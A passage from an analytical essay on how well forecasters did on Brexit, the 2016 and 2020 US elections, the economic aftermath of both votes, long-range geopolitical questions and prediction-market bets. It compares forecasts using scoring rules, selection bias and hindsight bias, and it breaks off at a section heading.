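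Forecasters don't have to wait five elections to check how much polling error to assume, because they can look up past errors, as FiveThirtyEight did. This shows only whether the assumed error is about the right size, and only if future polls are as reliable as past ones.

Some faults in a forecast can be found before the election. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) points out that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the presidency even if he won California, one of the most Democratic states. If Trump won California, he would almost certainly be winning nearly everywhere, so the model was linking the states too weakly. The Economist's team found bugs in its own model after questioning an early version that gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. Fixing the bugs and strengthening the links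 between states lowered the figure only to 98%.

### What the state races add

A presidential election consists of 51 smaller contests, or 56 counting the districts in Maine and Nebraska that choose their own electors. *Election forecast performance* (2016) scored nine forecasts on these contests, and the table below shows some of those forecasts. The weighted score multiplies each squared error by the number of electors at stake, so it is roughly the number of electors a forecaster got wrong. The last row uses the 2012 results as a forecast for 2016, which was wrong in seven of the 56 contests.

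| Forecast | Average Brier score | Weighted score (electors) |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.066 | 49 |
| The New York Times | 0.076 | 65 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 0.077 | 63 |
| Daily Kos | 0.080 | 69 |
| HuffPost | 0.090 | 81 |
| 2012 map | 0.125 | 100 |

These scores are much better than a coin toss because most states are easy to predict. The few hard ones determine the ranking. Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin account for about half of FiveThirtyEight's total error, and HuffPost and Daily Kos did worst because they were nearly sure Clinton would win each of those states.

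The ranking also depends a little on the scoring rule. BuzzFeed News found that the log score penalized Daily Kos more heavily for its confident forecast in Michigan. In that year's Senate races, FiveThirtyEight's main model beat The New York Times on the Brier score but lost on the log score, because the model gave the Democrat in Wisconsin too high a chance of winning.

A forecast's score also depends on how hard that year's election was to predict. BuzzFeed News reported that even the best forecasts of 2016 scored worse than every high-profile forecast of 2012, but this does not show that forecasters had become worse at their work.

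Another test is to count the wrong calls across the states. *Election forecast performance* used each forecaster's own probabilities to calculate how many contests it should have expected to call wrong. The answer was 5.4 for FiveThirtyEight and 1.25 for HuffPost, and each called five wrong. FiveThirtyEight's confidence was therefore about right, and HuffPost's was far too high.

Princeton's forecast also passed this test, despite giving Clinton a 99% chance of winning the election. It correctly gave North Carolina to Trump and missed only four states, and BuzzFeed News found that it called more states correctly than any other forecast BuzzFeed examined. Wang's mistake about shared error mattered most for the presidency, but it barely affects a state-by-state score.

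Shared error also limits how much the states can teach. Grimmer and colleagues work this out for a forecaster who predicts N contests in each of T elections. Let σ² be the variance of a single right-or-wrong call, and ρ the correlation between being right in one state and being right in another in the same year. The uncertainty about the forecaster's true accuracy is then:

variance = σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ (N × T) + σ²ρ ÷ T

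Adding contests shrinks only the first term, and shrinking the second requires more elections. If ρ is 0.2, the 51 contests provide as much information as 4.6 independent ones would, and using thousands of counties instead raises that number only to 5.

Scoring forecasts on state races considerably reduces the number of elections needed to tell them apart. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly true. Using state Brier scores, it took 21 elections to distinguish the true model from The Economist's forecast and 22 to distinguish it from PredictIt's prices. Using the average error in electoral votes, The Economist's forecast was still indistinguishable from the true model after 1,000 elections.

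The real scores for 2020 were close too. *Scoring 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Predictions* compared three forecasts on 12 competitive states, where The Economist lost 7.36 bits, PredictIt 7.40 and FiveThirtyEight 7.89. The gap between best and worst amounts to odds of only 1.4 to 1, and shared errors make even that an overstatement. Giving each candidate a 50% chance in every state would have lost 12 bits. These scores are enough to show that all three forecasts were better than guessing, but not which was best.

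### Leave and Trump together

Fisher and Shorrocks gave Leave a 33.5% chance, and FiveThirtyEight gave Trump 29%. If the two results were independent, the chance of both was 0.335 × 0.29, or 10%, and the chance of at least one was 1 − (0.665 × 0.71), or 53%. Someone who believed both forecasts should therefore have thought at least one upset slightly more likely than not.

Bookmakers gave Leave a 23.3% chance, and Betfair gave Trump 21%. If the two votes are treated as independent, these odds imply a 5% chance of both results and a 39% chance of at least one. The two results together therefore favour the two forecasts over the betting odds by 2 to 1, which is still weak evidence.

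The 10% chance of both upsets can be right even if the two votes were closely linked. It is the chance of Leave multiplied by the chance of Trump once Leave had won, and FiveThirtyEight published its 29% for Trump in November, after the British result was known. The 10% is therefore right if the 29% took proper account of Brexit. The 53% chance of at least one upset is less certain, because calculating it requires Trump's chance if Remain had won. If that had been 20%, the chance of at least one upset would have been 47%.

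It is less clear whether the forecasters who gave 29% took proper account of Brexit. An anti-establishment mood common to both countries would not justify raising the figure, because American polls would already have picked up that mood among American voters. The question is whether the errors in British polls should have led Americans to expect errors in their own.

There is some reason to think the two misses had a common cause, because pollsters in both countries reached too many graduates, who leaned towards Remain and Clinton. But late deciders helped Trump and slightly hurt Leave, and on balance the pollsters' adjustments made the British polls worse and the American ones better.

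A cautious forecaster could have responded to Brexit by allowing for larger errors. With Clinton leading by 2.2 points, increasing the typical error from 4 points to 5 raises Trump's chance from 29% to 33%. Keeping the error at 4 points but taking a point off her lead, on the theory that pollsters everywhere were missing the same kind of voter, raises it to 38%, so Clinton remains the favourite in both cases. The link between the two votes was probably real but weak, and the 10% and 53% are reasonable rough figures.

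### Choosing the cases that surprised people

People study the forecasts for Brexit and Trump because they went wrong, and rarely study forecasts in which the favourite won. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would look bad if judged only on upsets, since they too would have given each winner less than an even chance.

Suppose there are 20 important votes, each with a favourite who has an 80% chance of winning. The chance of at least two upsets is 93%. Critics could then pick out two of the upsets and truthfully say that the forecasters got both wrong, even though every probability was correct. FiveThirtyEight gave the eventual winners of the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections chances of 91%, 29% and 89%. The favourites' chances were therefore 91%, 71% and 89%, and if those were correct, there was a 42% chance that at least one favourite would lose.

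The same problem arises within one election. In *Chance*, Barnett objected to people condemning FiveThirtyEight for its forecasts in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, because judging a model by what turned out to be its weakest predictions is biased against it. A fair test also includes the states the model got right.

Judging forecasts by a single result also favors anyone who happened to be right. Someone who said Trump was certain to win gets a perfect score and beats FiveThirtyEight by 3.4 to 1. When many people make bold predictions, a few will always have picked the winner, so one success doesn't separate the insightful ones from the lucky.

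Hindsight bias makes all of this worse. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it had seemed, or should have seemed, beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with accounts of obscure events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how an event ended rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

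After November 2016, the white working class of the Midwest and the surplus of graduates in the polls looked like obvious warnings. But at the time there were also warnings that pointed the other way, such as the polls' underestimate of Obama's lead in 2012. Hindsight may also have influenced Wang's revised estimate, given in 2020, of a 68% chance of a Clinton win.

The bias isn't universal, since the Good Judgment Open forecasters raised their estimate of Remain's chance after it lost. People who have published an estimate may be more inclined to defend it than to claim they knew better.

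### How readers understood the probabilities

Much of the anger at forecasters came from people who had taken a 71% or 85% chance to mean that Clinton would win. Others confused the chance of winning with the share of the vote, and the two can be far apart. On 1 September 2020, for example, The Economist's model gave Biden 54% of the two-party vote and an 87% chance of winning the presidency.

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people interpret such numbers. They showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race, randomly assigning each person to see the favoured candidate's expected vote share, the chance of winning, or both. Everyone then estimated both figures. The table gives the average answers for the strongest forecast.

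| Respondents saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide and were about 7 points surer of who would win, on a scale of 0 to 100. Yet they judged the 87% chance of winning to be only 70%. Part of the problem was that some people confused the chance of winning with the share of the vote. Of those who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave roughly that number as the vote share, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both. Across the whole experiment, 38% of people gave identical answers to the questions about vote share and chance of winning.

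Westwood and colleagues treat 55% of the vote and an 87% chance of winning as the same forecast, but the two aren't quite equivalent. Half of the people shown vote shares also saw a 2-point margin of error. A candidate on 55% with that margin is almost certain to win. For 87% to be correct, the typical error has to be more than 4 points. So the experiment can't establish exactly how much people's expectations should have differed between the two formats. It still shows that a win probability makes many people expect a much larger victory than the forecast implies, since an 87% chance of winning can't reasonably be read as 65% of the vote.

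The other experiment was a game about turnout. Each of 1,171 people received $15 and joined a team for each of five rounds. Voting for the team cost $1, a win earned $2 and a loss cost $2. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's vote share and its chance of winning, both of which the researchers had made up at random. People voted less as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. Compared with an even chance, a 30% or 70% chance lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 10% or 90% chance lowered it by 6.9.

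Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect, and Westwood and colleagues conclude that probabilities discourage voting in a way that shares don't. This is a fair description of what happens with news coverage, where probabilities swing much more widely than shares, but it is less convincing as a claim about how people think. The estimated effect of a one-point change was similar for both numbers, 0.17 for the probability and 0.13 for the share, but shares ranged only from 40% to 60%, which made their effect hard to measure.

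Westwood and colleagues raise the possibility that Clinton lost the election because of the forecasts. The websites that published win probabilities had left-leaning audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats in a long-running academic survey expected her to win "by quite a bit". In the survey's data since 1952, people who expected either candidate to win by that much were around 2.5% less likely to vote. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, so a small effect on turnout would have been enough to change the result there.

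The evidence falls well short of showing that forecasts hurt Clinton by discouraging her supporters from voting. Players in the game were spending a dollar on a made-up team, while real voters have loyalties and habits. The survey can't show whether confidence kept people at home or whether less interested people were more confident. To hurt Clinton, a forecast would also have had to discourage her supporters more than Trump's, and in the game people on the weaker side stayed away too.

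Showing the vote share next to the probability reduced the confusion in the first experiment but didn't make people's estimates of the candidate's chance more accurate. Another remedy is to present the odds as frequencies, such as 29 wins in 100 simulated elections. FiveThirtyEight used displays of this kind in 2020. Gelman and colleagues report that such displays improved people's estimates in several experiments, though in one of them fewer than 20% of participants worked out how to read an animated version correctly.

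Gelman and colleagues quote FiveThirtyEight's designers, who had the impression that regular readers thought the site had described the 2016 election fairly well, while people who had looked only at the headline number thought it had "bungled it".

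## Forecasts of what would follow the votes

Many economists and investors expected a sudden shock if Leave or Trump won. But American shares recovered within a day of Trump's win, and the British economy slowed gradually instead of falling into recession.

### Forecasts that depend on an "if"

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first. If an economist predicts that a recession would follow a Leave vote, but Remain wins, nobody finds out whether the economist was right. Warnings are especially hard to score, because if a warning persuades enough voters, the forecast can't be tested.

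After a Leave victory, some of these forecasts are easy to check, such as whether there would be a recession. But a forecast that the economy will be 3.6% smaller than after a Remain vote compares two futures, and only one of them happens. To score it, someone has to estimate the counterfactual, which is how the economy would have done after a Remain vote, and that estimate can be wrong too.

### The Treasury's forecast

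HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, published its forecast in *The immediate economic impact of leaving the EU* (2016), a month before the referendum. The forecast covered the two years from the third quarter of 2016 to the second quarter of 2018, according to the National Audit Office. George Osborne, the chancellor, who was campaigning for Remain, wrote in the foreword that a Leave vote would "push our economy into a recession".

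The Treasury added up three effects. Uncertain businesses and households would put off spending. Firms would cut investment and jobs early because they expected less trade with the EU later. Falling asset prices and higher borrowing costs would then make both problems worse. To estimate the first effect, the Treasury built an index of uncertainty and used past data to work out how much the economy usually shrinks when the index rises.

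The Treasury modelled two scenarios. In the "shock" scenario, Britain negotiated a trade deal with the EU, and uncertainty rose to just below its peak in the recession of the early 1990s. In the "severe shock" scenario, Britain fell back on World Trade Organization rules, and uncertainty and market volatility rose by about 50% more. Both scenarios assumed that the Bank of England would not change monetary policy to limit the damage.

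The recession in the milder scenario was very shallow. The economist Andrew Lilico pointed out in The Spectator that output fell by only 0.1% in each of four quarters. If it had instead fallen by 0.2% in two non-consecutive quarters and stayed flat in the other two, the loss would have been the same, but there would have been no recession, which requires two consecutive quarters of decline. The economy had been growing by about 0.6% a quarter. At that rate, a 3.6% loss after two years would still have left it about 1% larger than at the time of the vote. The government's press notice left this out and announced a "year-long recession" with "at least 500,000 jobs lost".

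### What happened by mid-2018

GDP grew in every quarter after the vote, according to Full Fact's *Has there been a recession since the EU referendum?*. The table compares the Treasury's figures, all relative to a Remain vote, with the outcomes. The figures for jobs and house prices come from a Telegraph article quoted in Kiwiblog's *How have the Brexit predictions gone* (2018). The sterling figure comes from *Brexit forecasters* (2017), a review by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR). The GDP estimate is from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, as quoted by the New Statesman (2018).

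| Measure | Shock scenario | Severe shock scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −3.6% | −6.0% | grew, but was an estimated 2–2.5% smaller than without the referendum |
| Unemployment rate | +1.6 points | +2.4 points | fell from 4.9% to 4.0% |
| People unemployed | +520,000 | +820,000 | fell by about 270,000 |
| House prices | −10% | −18% | rose by about 7% |
| Sterling | −12% | −15% | fell by about 10% |

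Critics compared the rise in house prices with the Treasury's predicted fall, which is a little unfair because the prediction was relative to prices after a Remain vote. Prices that rose by 7% could still have been 10% lower than after a Remain vote, if they would have risen by 19% in that case. That defence doesn't work for the unemployment forecast. Unemployment was 4.0% in the second quarter of 2018, the lowest rate since 1975, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express. The Treasury would have been right only if the rate after a Remain vote had been 2.4%.

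The Treasury correctly forecast a loss of GDP but overestimated its size. It forecast a loss of 3.6%, about one and a half times the OBR's figure of 2–2.5%. The OBR's figure comes from studies that compare the UK with a "doppelganger", a mix of other countries whose economies had previously moved like Britain's.

Comparing the outcome with forecasts made before the referendum gives a smaller loss than the doppelganger studies do. Economists who assumed a Remain vote had expected, on average, growth of 6.5% between 2015 and 2018, but actual growth was 4.9%, according to Institute for Fiscal Studies figures in Full Fact's *How accurate have Brexit forecasts been since the referendum?* (2018). Those studies probably show a larger loss because other economies did better than expected. NIESR found that forecasters had raised their predictions for the euro area's growth in 2017 while lowering those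 for the UK.

Economists who revised their forecasts after the vote expected total growth of 4.4%, close to the actual figure. However, they predicted a sharp drop in growth in 2017 and a rebound in 2018, whereas growth slowed gradually.

Part of the reason is that households kept spending. NIESR reported that consumption grew by 2.8% in 2016, the fastest rate since 2007, and that the savings ratio then fell to its lowest level since at least 1963. The Bank of England also loosened monetary policy, whereas the Treasury had assumed it would take no action. This partly excuses the forecast, and the Treasury could fairly say that the Bank's response was hard to predict, since the governor had warned that a Leave vote would slow growth and raise inflation at the same time.

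Some other forecasters did better without that excuse. According to NIESR, its own forecast and that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) were relatively accurate, while the campaign group Economists for Brexit wrongly expected growth to speed up. NIESR was judging its own forecast, but the comparison suggests that the Treasury was among the more pessimistic forecasters.

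### Two estimates of the loss by 2025

Before the vote, economists on average expected Brexit to reduce GDP by about 4% in the long run, according to studies collected by the International Monetary Fund. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by early 2025 UK GDP per head was 6% to 8% lower than it would have been without Brexit. The 6% and 8% figures come from separate methods.

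The 8% estimate of Brexit's effect comes from comparing growth in GDP per head in the UK and 33 other advanced economies. The UK had grown at about the same rate as those countries in the decade before the vote, but it grew by only 4% over the following nine years. The estimate is the gap that opened between them. Because its size depends on how much each country counts, the comparison uses five weightings, including by size, by trade with the UK and equally. The fifth, called a synthetic control, uses an algorithm to find the mix of countries that best matches the UK before 2016. The gaps ranged from 6% to 10% and averaged 8%.

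The 6% comes from a survey of about 7,000 British firms, which together employ about a tenth of private-sector workers. Bloom and colleagues scored each firm's ties to the EU before the referendum from 0 to 1, averaging six measures such as exports, imports and EU workers. They checked whether growth slowed more after the vote at firms with closer ties. For a firm with the average score of 0.1, investment growth was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than for a firm with no ties, which adds up to about 12% over seven years. Employment and productivity growth were each about half a point a year lower. Combining the three effects gives a GDP loss of 6%.

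Each method has a serious weakness. The comparison of countries attributes to Brexit anything else that set Britain apart, such as the effects of the pandemic. The survey method assumes that Brexit did not affect firms with no EU ties. If those firms suffered too, the true loss is larger, but if they gained workers and customers from firms with EU ties, it is smaller. Firms with close EU ties had been growing faster than the rest before 2016, and if that advantage would have faded anyway, the method wrongly attributes some of the slowdown to Brexit. Bloom and colleagues found no significant effect on sales, perhaps because Brexit raised prices. Still, the US economy and the pandemic distort the first method much more than the second, so the fact that both show a large loss is some evidence that the loss was large.

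### How much of the gap is Brexit?

The economist Julian Jessop accepts that Brexit had costs but thinks the 8% figure is almost entirely wrong. In *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, he points out that the UK's total GDP has grown by about 12% since 2016, faster than in France, Germany, Italy or Japan. With another 8%, Britain would have grown faster than any other large rich economy except the United States. He finds that GDP per head grew slightly less than in France and slightly more than in Germany.

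Jessop objects mainly to the choice of comparison countries. The United States makes up 61.4% of the synthetic control, followed by Estonia and Greece, while France and Germany aren't in it. American growth benefited from cheap energy, government spending and the AI boom.

This objection is good against the upper estimates but weaker against the lower ones. The smallest of the five gaps, 6%, comes from giving the most weight to large, nearby economies. Bloom replied, in a BBC report carried by Hiru News, that Britain had been growing fast before the vote and could have partly kept up with the United States. Germany is also a questionable comparison because it relied heavily on Russian gas before the 2022 energy shock.

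Jessop also doubts that employment would have been up to 4% higher without Brexit, because unemployment has averaged little more than 4% since 2016. Extra migrants could in principle have filled the jobs, but *The costs of separation* (Springford and Spisak, 2026) reports that Britain's post-Brexit migration rules have increased the number of foreign-born workers by about 207,000 overall. The employment estimate therefore seems too high, unless many more British people would have looked for work.

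The OBR estimates that Brexit will lower productivity by 4% in the long run. It assumes that trade will be 15% lower than if the UK had stayed in the EU, but Jessop thinks the true figure is at most a few per cent. Springford and Spisak, writing for the Centre for European Reform, put the loss of exports to the EU at about 12% and of imports at about 16%. On this evidence, a loss of 4% to 6% looks easier to defend than one of 8%.

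The delay is easier to explain than the size. Britain didn't formally leave the EU until January 2020, and new trade rules took effect only in 2021. In early 2019, around 55% of the surveyed firms named Brexit as one of their top three sources of uncertainty, up from just under 40% after the vote. The Treasury had warned that the uncertainty "could last up to a decade or more", but it still forecast a sharp loss in the first two years.

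### What investors expected from a Trump win

In America, the clearest conditional forecast came from share prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2016), in *What do financial markets think of the 2016 election?*, treated the price of shares before an election as an average of two values:

share price = P × C + (1 − P) × T

P is the chance that Clinton wins, C is what shares would be worth if she won, and T is what they would be worth if Trump won. If news changes P but not C or T, the change in price equals the change in P times (C − T).

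The first presidential debate, on the evening of 26 September, was that kind of news. While Clinton and Trump were debating, her chance of winning the election rose from 63% to 69% on Betfair, and futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by 0.71%. Dividing 0.71% by 0.06, the rise in her chance of winning, suggests that investors thought shares would be worth about 12% less under Trump than under Clinton. The index typically moves by 0.18% in the same two hours on other Mondays, so anything from 6% to 18% is plausible.

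Share prices already reflected some chance of a Trump win, so his victory should have lowered them by less than the full 12%. With Clinton's chance of winning at 78% on election morning, the estimate implied a fall of about 9% if Trump won and a rise of nearly 3% if Clinton did.

On election night, futures fell sharply once Trump's victory became clear. They began to recover at about 2 a.m. in New York, and American shares closed higher that day. By early December the S&P 500 was about 2.5% above its level before the election (Zitzewitz, 2016, *Markets were wary of a Trump presidency. What changed?*), roughly the rise the estimate had implied for a Clinton win.

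The first hours of trading showed that Wolfers and Zitzewitz had measured investors' beliefs fairly well, but those beliefs turned out to be a poor forecast. Zitzewitz compares overnight traders to a poll sample, because their views may not match those of everyone who trades the next day. In the previous eight years, the S&P 500 had moved by 3% or more after hours 30 times. About a fifth of those moves had completely reversed by the next day's close, and another fifth had more than doubled.

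He also thinks investors changed their minds about which of Trump's policies would come first. The only policy Trump mentioned in his victory speech was infrastructure spending, which made higher spending seem more likely and a trade war less likely. This explanation came after the event, but it fits how markets moved. Shares and currencies in Latin America and East Asia still did badly, as investors had expected, while the yield on 30-year US government bonds, which had fallen on election night, had its largest one-day rise since 1996.

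Wolfers gave Marketplace (2016) a simpler explanation, that traders had focused on the stark differences between a Trump and a Clinton presidency and forgotten how much of investing has little to do with Washington. The Treasury may have made a similar mistake when it modelled the effects of a Leave vote on British households, many of which carried on shopping after the vote.

### Too much at first, too little later

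The table compares forecast and estimated losses of UK GDP. The first estimate comes from the studies cited by the OBR and the other two from Bloom and colleagues. The 4% is the pre-vote consensus forecast of the long-run loss. Bloom and colleagues note in *Brexit's slow‑burn hit to the UK economy* that forecasters expected most of that loss within five years.

| Date | Forecast loss | Estimated loss |
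|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | 3.6% (Treasury) | 2–2.5% |
| 2021 | about 4% (consensus) | 4–6% |
| Early 2025 | about 4% (consensus) | 6–8% |

*Brexit as a Forecasting Laboratory* (Leiser, 2026) describes this as an error of timing and rejects the charge that economists overstated Brexit's costs. Bloom and colleagues' figures support that conclusion for the long-run consensus, but the Treasury clearly overstated the cost of the first two years.

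Only the British case covers both halves of this pattern. Investors overestimated the immediate damage from Trump's victory, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz made no checkable forecast for the following decade. The idea that forecasters underestimate gradual losses therefore rests on one country and a disputed estimate. The consensus forecast was about right if the OBR's 4% is correct, but if Jessop is correct, it was probably too high and economists overestimated the damage at every stage.

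Sterling fell immediately after the referendum, by about as much as most forecasters had expected, and British shares dropped by 11% in dollar terms, partly because of the weaker pound. Currencies can adjust overnight, while firms take years to change their investment, hiring and trade. The Treasury's error may therefore have come partly from expecting the whole economy to react as fast as a financial market. That can't explain the American miss, because investors misjudged how a Trump victory would affect share prices, which can also move overnight.

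## Whether forecasters underestimate change in general

Many people concluded from Brexit and Trump that forecasters fail to see abrupt change coming. The economist Ormerod makes a similar argument in *Venezuela proves farce of political forecasting*, based on the American intervention that ousted Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which almost no Western specialist predicted. He calls the failure to predict major political changes "endemic".

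Both of his examples are changes that happened. Relying on them is like judging election forecasts only by the upsets, because it leaves out the revolutions and secessions that forecasters expected but that never came. A fair test needs a list of possible changes drawn up in advance, with a probability for each. If 20 changes on a list of 100 happen and the average forecast was 12%, the forecasters underestimated change.

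### Bombs and borders, 1988 to 2022

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the longest test of this kind. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question about a slightly different list of 21. He also asked them 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, or through force or negotiation between states. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

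The lists left out changes that were almost unthinkable, such as Iceland acquiring nuclear weapons, and included ones an attentive newspaper reader could imagine, such as a change to the border between Russia and Ukraine. This choice largely determined the base rates. Over 25 years, nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change (23%), and five of the 42 nuclear questions ended in a new nuclear power (12%).

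| Kind of change | Within | Share that happened | Average error of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border change | 5 years | 10% | 3 points too low |
| Border change | 10 years | 13% | 1 point too low |
| Border change | 25 years | 23% | 3 points too low |
| New nuclear power | 5 years | 2% | 2 points too high |
| New nuclear power | 10 years | 10% | about right |
| New nuclear power | 25 years | 12% | 6 points too high |

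The forecasters underestimated border changes and overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues describe the border error as statistically significant only at five years, but their interval for 25 years, from 5 points too low to 1 point too low, also excludes zero.

I wouldn't put much weight on either error. Each border question counts for 2.5 points, so the underestimate at 5 and 25 years would almost disappear if one fewer border had changed. Three of the nine changes involved Ethiopia, so events in a single region could have moved the total by more than one. The nuclear result is just as fragile. If Iran had tested a bomb by 2013, it would have counted on both the 1988 and 1997 lists, raising the share of new nuclear powers from five in 42 to seven in 42 and removing most of the 6-point overestimate.

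The answer scale also pushed the forecasts down. It ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, and Tetlock told people to answer 0 for any chance they thought was closer to 0 than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were 0. If those zeros stood for chances of 2% on average, the forecasters expected about 1.3 points more change than the scale recorded. That would explain nearly half of a 3-point underestimate of border changes and make the nuclear overestimate larger.

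The forecasters were better at telling where change was likely than these averages suggest. Over 25 years, people who didn't specialise in border disputes gave an average chance of 41% to the border changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't. The nine specialists did no better, with 37% and 14%. On nuclear weapons, specialists did clearly better, giving an average chance of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% from everyone else.

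On the 25-year border questions, both groups also beat a rule that always predicts no change, with a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.23, so they were not blind to change.

### Experts who were too sure

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* is the usual evidence that experts dismiss events that then happen. According to a review of its 2015 sequel, *Superforecasting*, Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. About 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) adds that experience, specialism and access to classified information made no difference.

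The 15% figure doesn't show that experts underestimate change, because it also includes cases where they expected change that didn't happen. As Collins describes it, Tetlock asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government keeping its position, losing it or strengthening it after the next election. Often one of the three was that things would stay much as they were. An expert who was certain that a government would fall, and so gave no points to its survival, added to the 15% if it survived.

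The two percentages also largely reflect the same errors. Suppose experts call 100 outcomes certain and therefore give no chance to the 200 alternatives, two for each outcome. If 27 of the certain outcomes fail to happen, 27 of the 200 alternatives must happen instead. That is 13.5%, close to the reported 15%. These experts were overconfident in whatever they predicted, including when they predicted change.

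Ormerod says the average expert in the book did not do much better than chance. Tetlock and colleagues reply that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Collins reports that the experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-third probability, but did beat undergraduates. The specialists also had trouble beating simple base rates when they forecast policy changes or the fall of leaders.

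The book does bear on abrupt change in one way, because it found that experts revised their beliefs too little after surprises. Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones, and worked out how far each should have revised a belief given the odds they had stated earlier. Foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. If the news should have raised a probability from 20% to 60%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 44% and a typical hedgehog at about 28%.

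Slow updating makes forecasters late to recognise a change that has begun, as Silver admitted he had been with Trump's nomination. It also makes them slow to give up on a change that isn't coming, as when a hedgehog keeps expecting a regime to collapse.

Social scientists have done no better at forecasting gradual shifts in society. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* describes two tournaments run in 2020 and 2021 by the Forecasting Collaborative, a group of researchers. Teams of academics received three years of data on up to 12 subjects, such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and predicted the monthly figures for the following year, which fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

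The organisers compared the teams with the average of three crude methods: a random forecast built from past data, the historical average and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, 86 teams did worse than the crude methods on nine of the 12 subjects. In the second, 120 teams did worse on eight. More than 800 members of the public saw the same data in the first tournament and did at least as well as the academics.

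These scores measure the size of the errors but not their direction, so they don't show whether the academics expected too much change or too little. They do show that knowing theories of social change didn't help much in the year of a large shock. Of the teams that finished in the top five on a subject, 62% relied on data and 30% on theory or intuition. The best teams in the first tournament usually didn't repeat their success in the second, which suggests that some had been lucky.

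### Betting against dramatic events

Bettors in prediction markets have often overestimated change. Carolyn Silverman and Timothy O'Brien of Bloomberg Opinion, writing in the Taipei Times (2025), examined 310 questions on the betting site Polymarket about whether Trump would do something, such as impose a tariff or fire an official. The questions closed between his inauguration in January 2025 and the end of September. On the day each question opened, bettors gave the action an average chance of 34%, but only 28% happened. Betting "no" every time would have made 12%, while betting "yes" every time would have lost 20%.

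About 87 of the 310 actions happened, while the prices implied 105. That gap of 18 would be hard to put down to chance if the questions were independent, since luck would typically move the total by about 8, but several questions could depend on the same tariff decision. Silverman and O'Brien left out questions that closed within two weeks of opening. On 93 of those, betting "no" lost 13% and betting "yes" lost 3%, so betting against Trump failed over short periods.

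In a much larger study, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades, covering nearly all of Polymarket, from November 2022 to March 2026. They tested for a pattern familiar from horse racing, in which bettors pay too much for outsiders and too little for favourites. They defined long shots as tickets that paid $1 if they won and sold for under 10 cents, an implied chance of less than 10%, and calculated what buyers would have earned by holding them to the end.

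In politics, bets on long shots lost 16% when each question counted equally and 46% when each dollar did. If every ticket had cost 8 cents, those losses would mean that about 7% or 4% of them paid out. Across all subjects, the result is much less clear. Bets on long shots lost 6% by question and 19% by dollar, but they gained 4% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related questions into events, such as all the questions about who would win the 2024 election, and counted each event once. Long shots had done worse in events with many questions and in events that attracted a lot of money. In sport, bets on long shots made money under both main methods.

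A long shot can be a bet against change. When bettors think a government is almost certain to fall, the 8-cent ticket pays out if it survives. So the study shows that people overpay for unlikely political outcomes, which are often but not always dramatic.

Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, offers more direct evidence from 41.6 million trades, apparently all on Kalshi, an American exchange. Traders bought too many "yes" contracts in markets that mostly ended in "no". Since "yes" usually means that something happens, this suggests that traders like to bet on events happening. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports a related error, that online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on both Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, which makes unlikely outcomes look likelier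 than they are.

Wagers on war are an exception. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long-shot bets on military markets won 52% of the time. Schneier's *Insider Betting on Polymarket* (2026) gives the definition of a long shot as a bet of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less. Such bets won 25% of the time in politics and 14% across the whole site. The Collective treats the 52% win rate as a sign of insider trading. If that is correct, the prices were too low because a few people knew what armed forces were about to do, and an ordinary forecaster could not have done as well.

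The odds on Brexit still gave Leave too small a chance if the combined forecast was about right. Those odds came from one heavily traded vote, while most of the recent evidence comes from thousands of smaller questions. People write such questions about dramatic possibilities in the news, many of which never happen. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found losses on long shots among both experienced and inexperienced accounts, and in markets without reported fees, so neither beginners nor fees can fully explain the losses.

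### Faster AI, slower hydrogen

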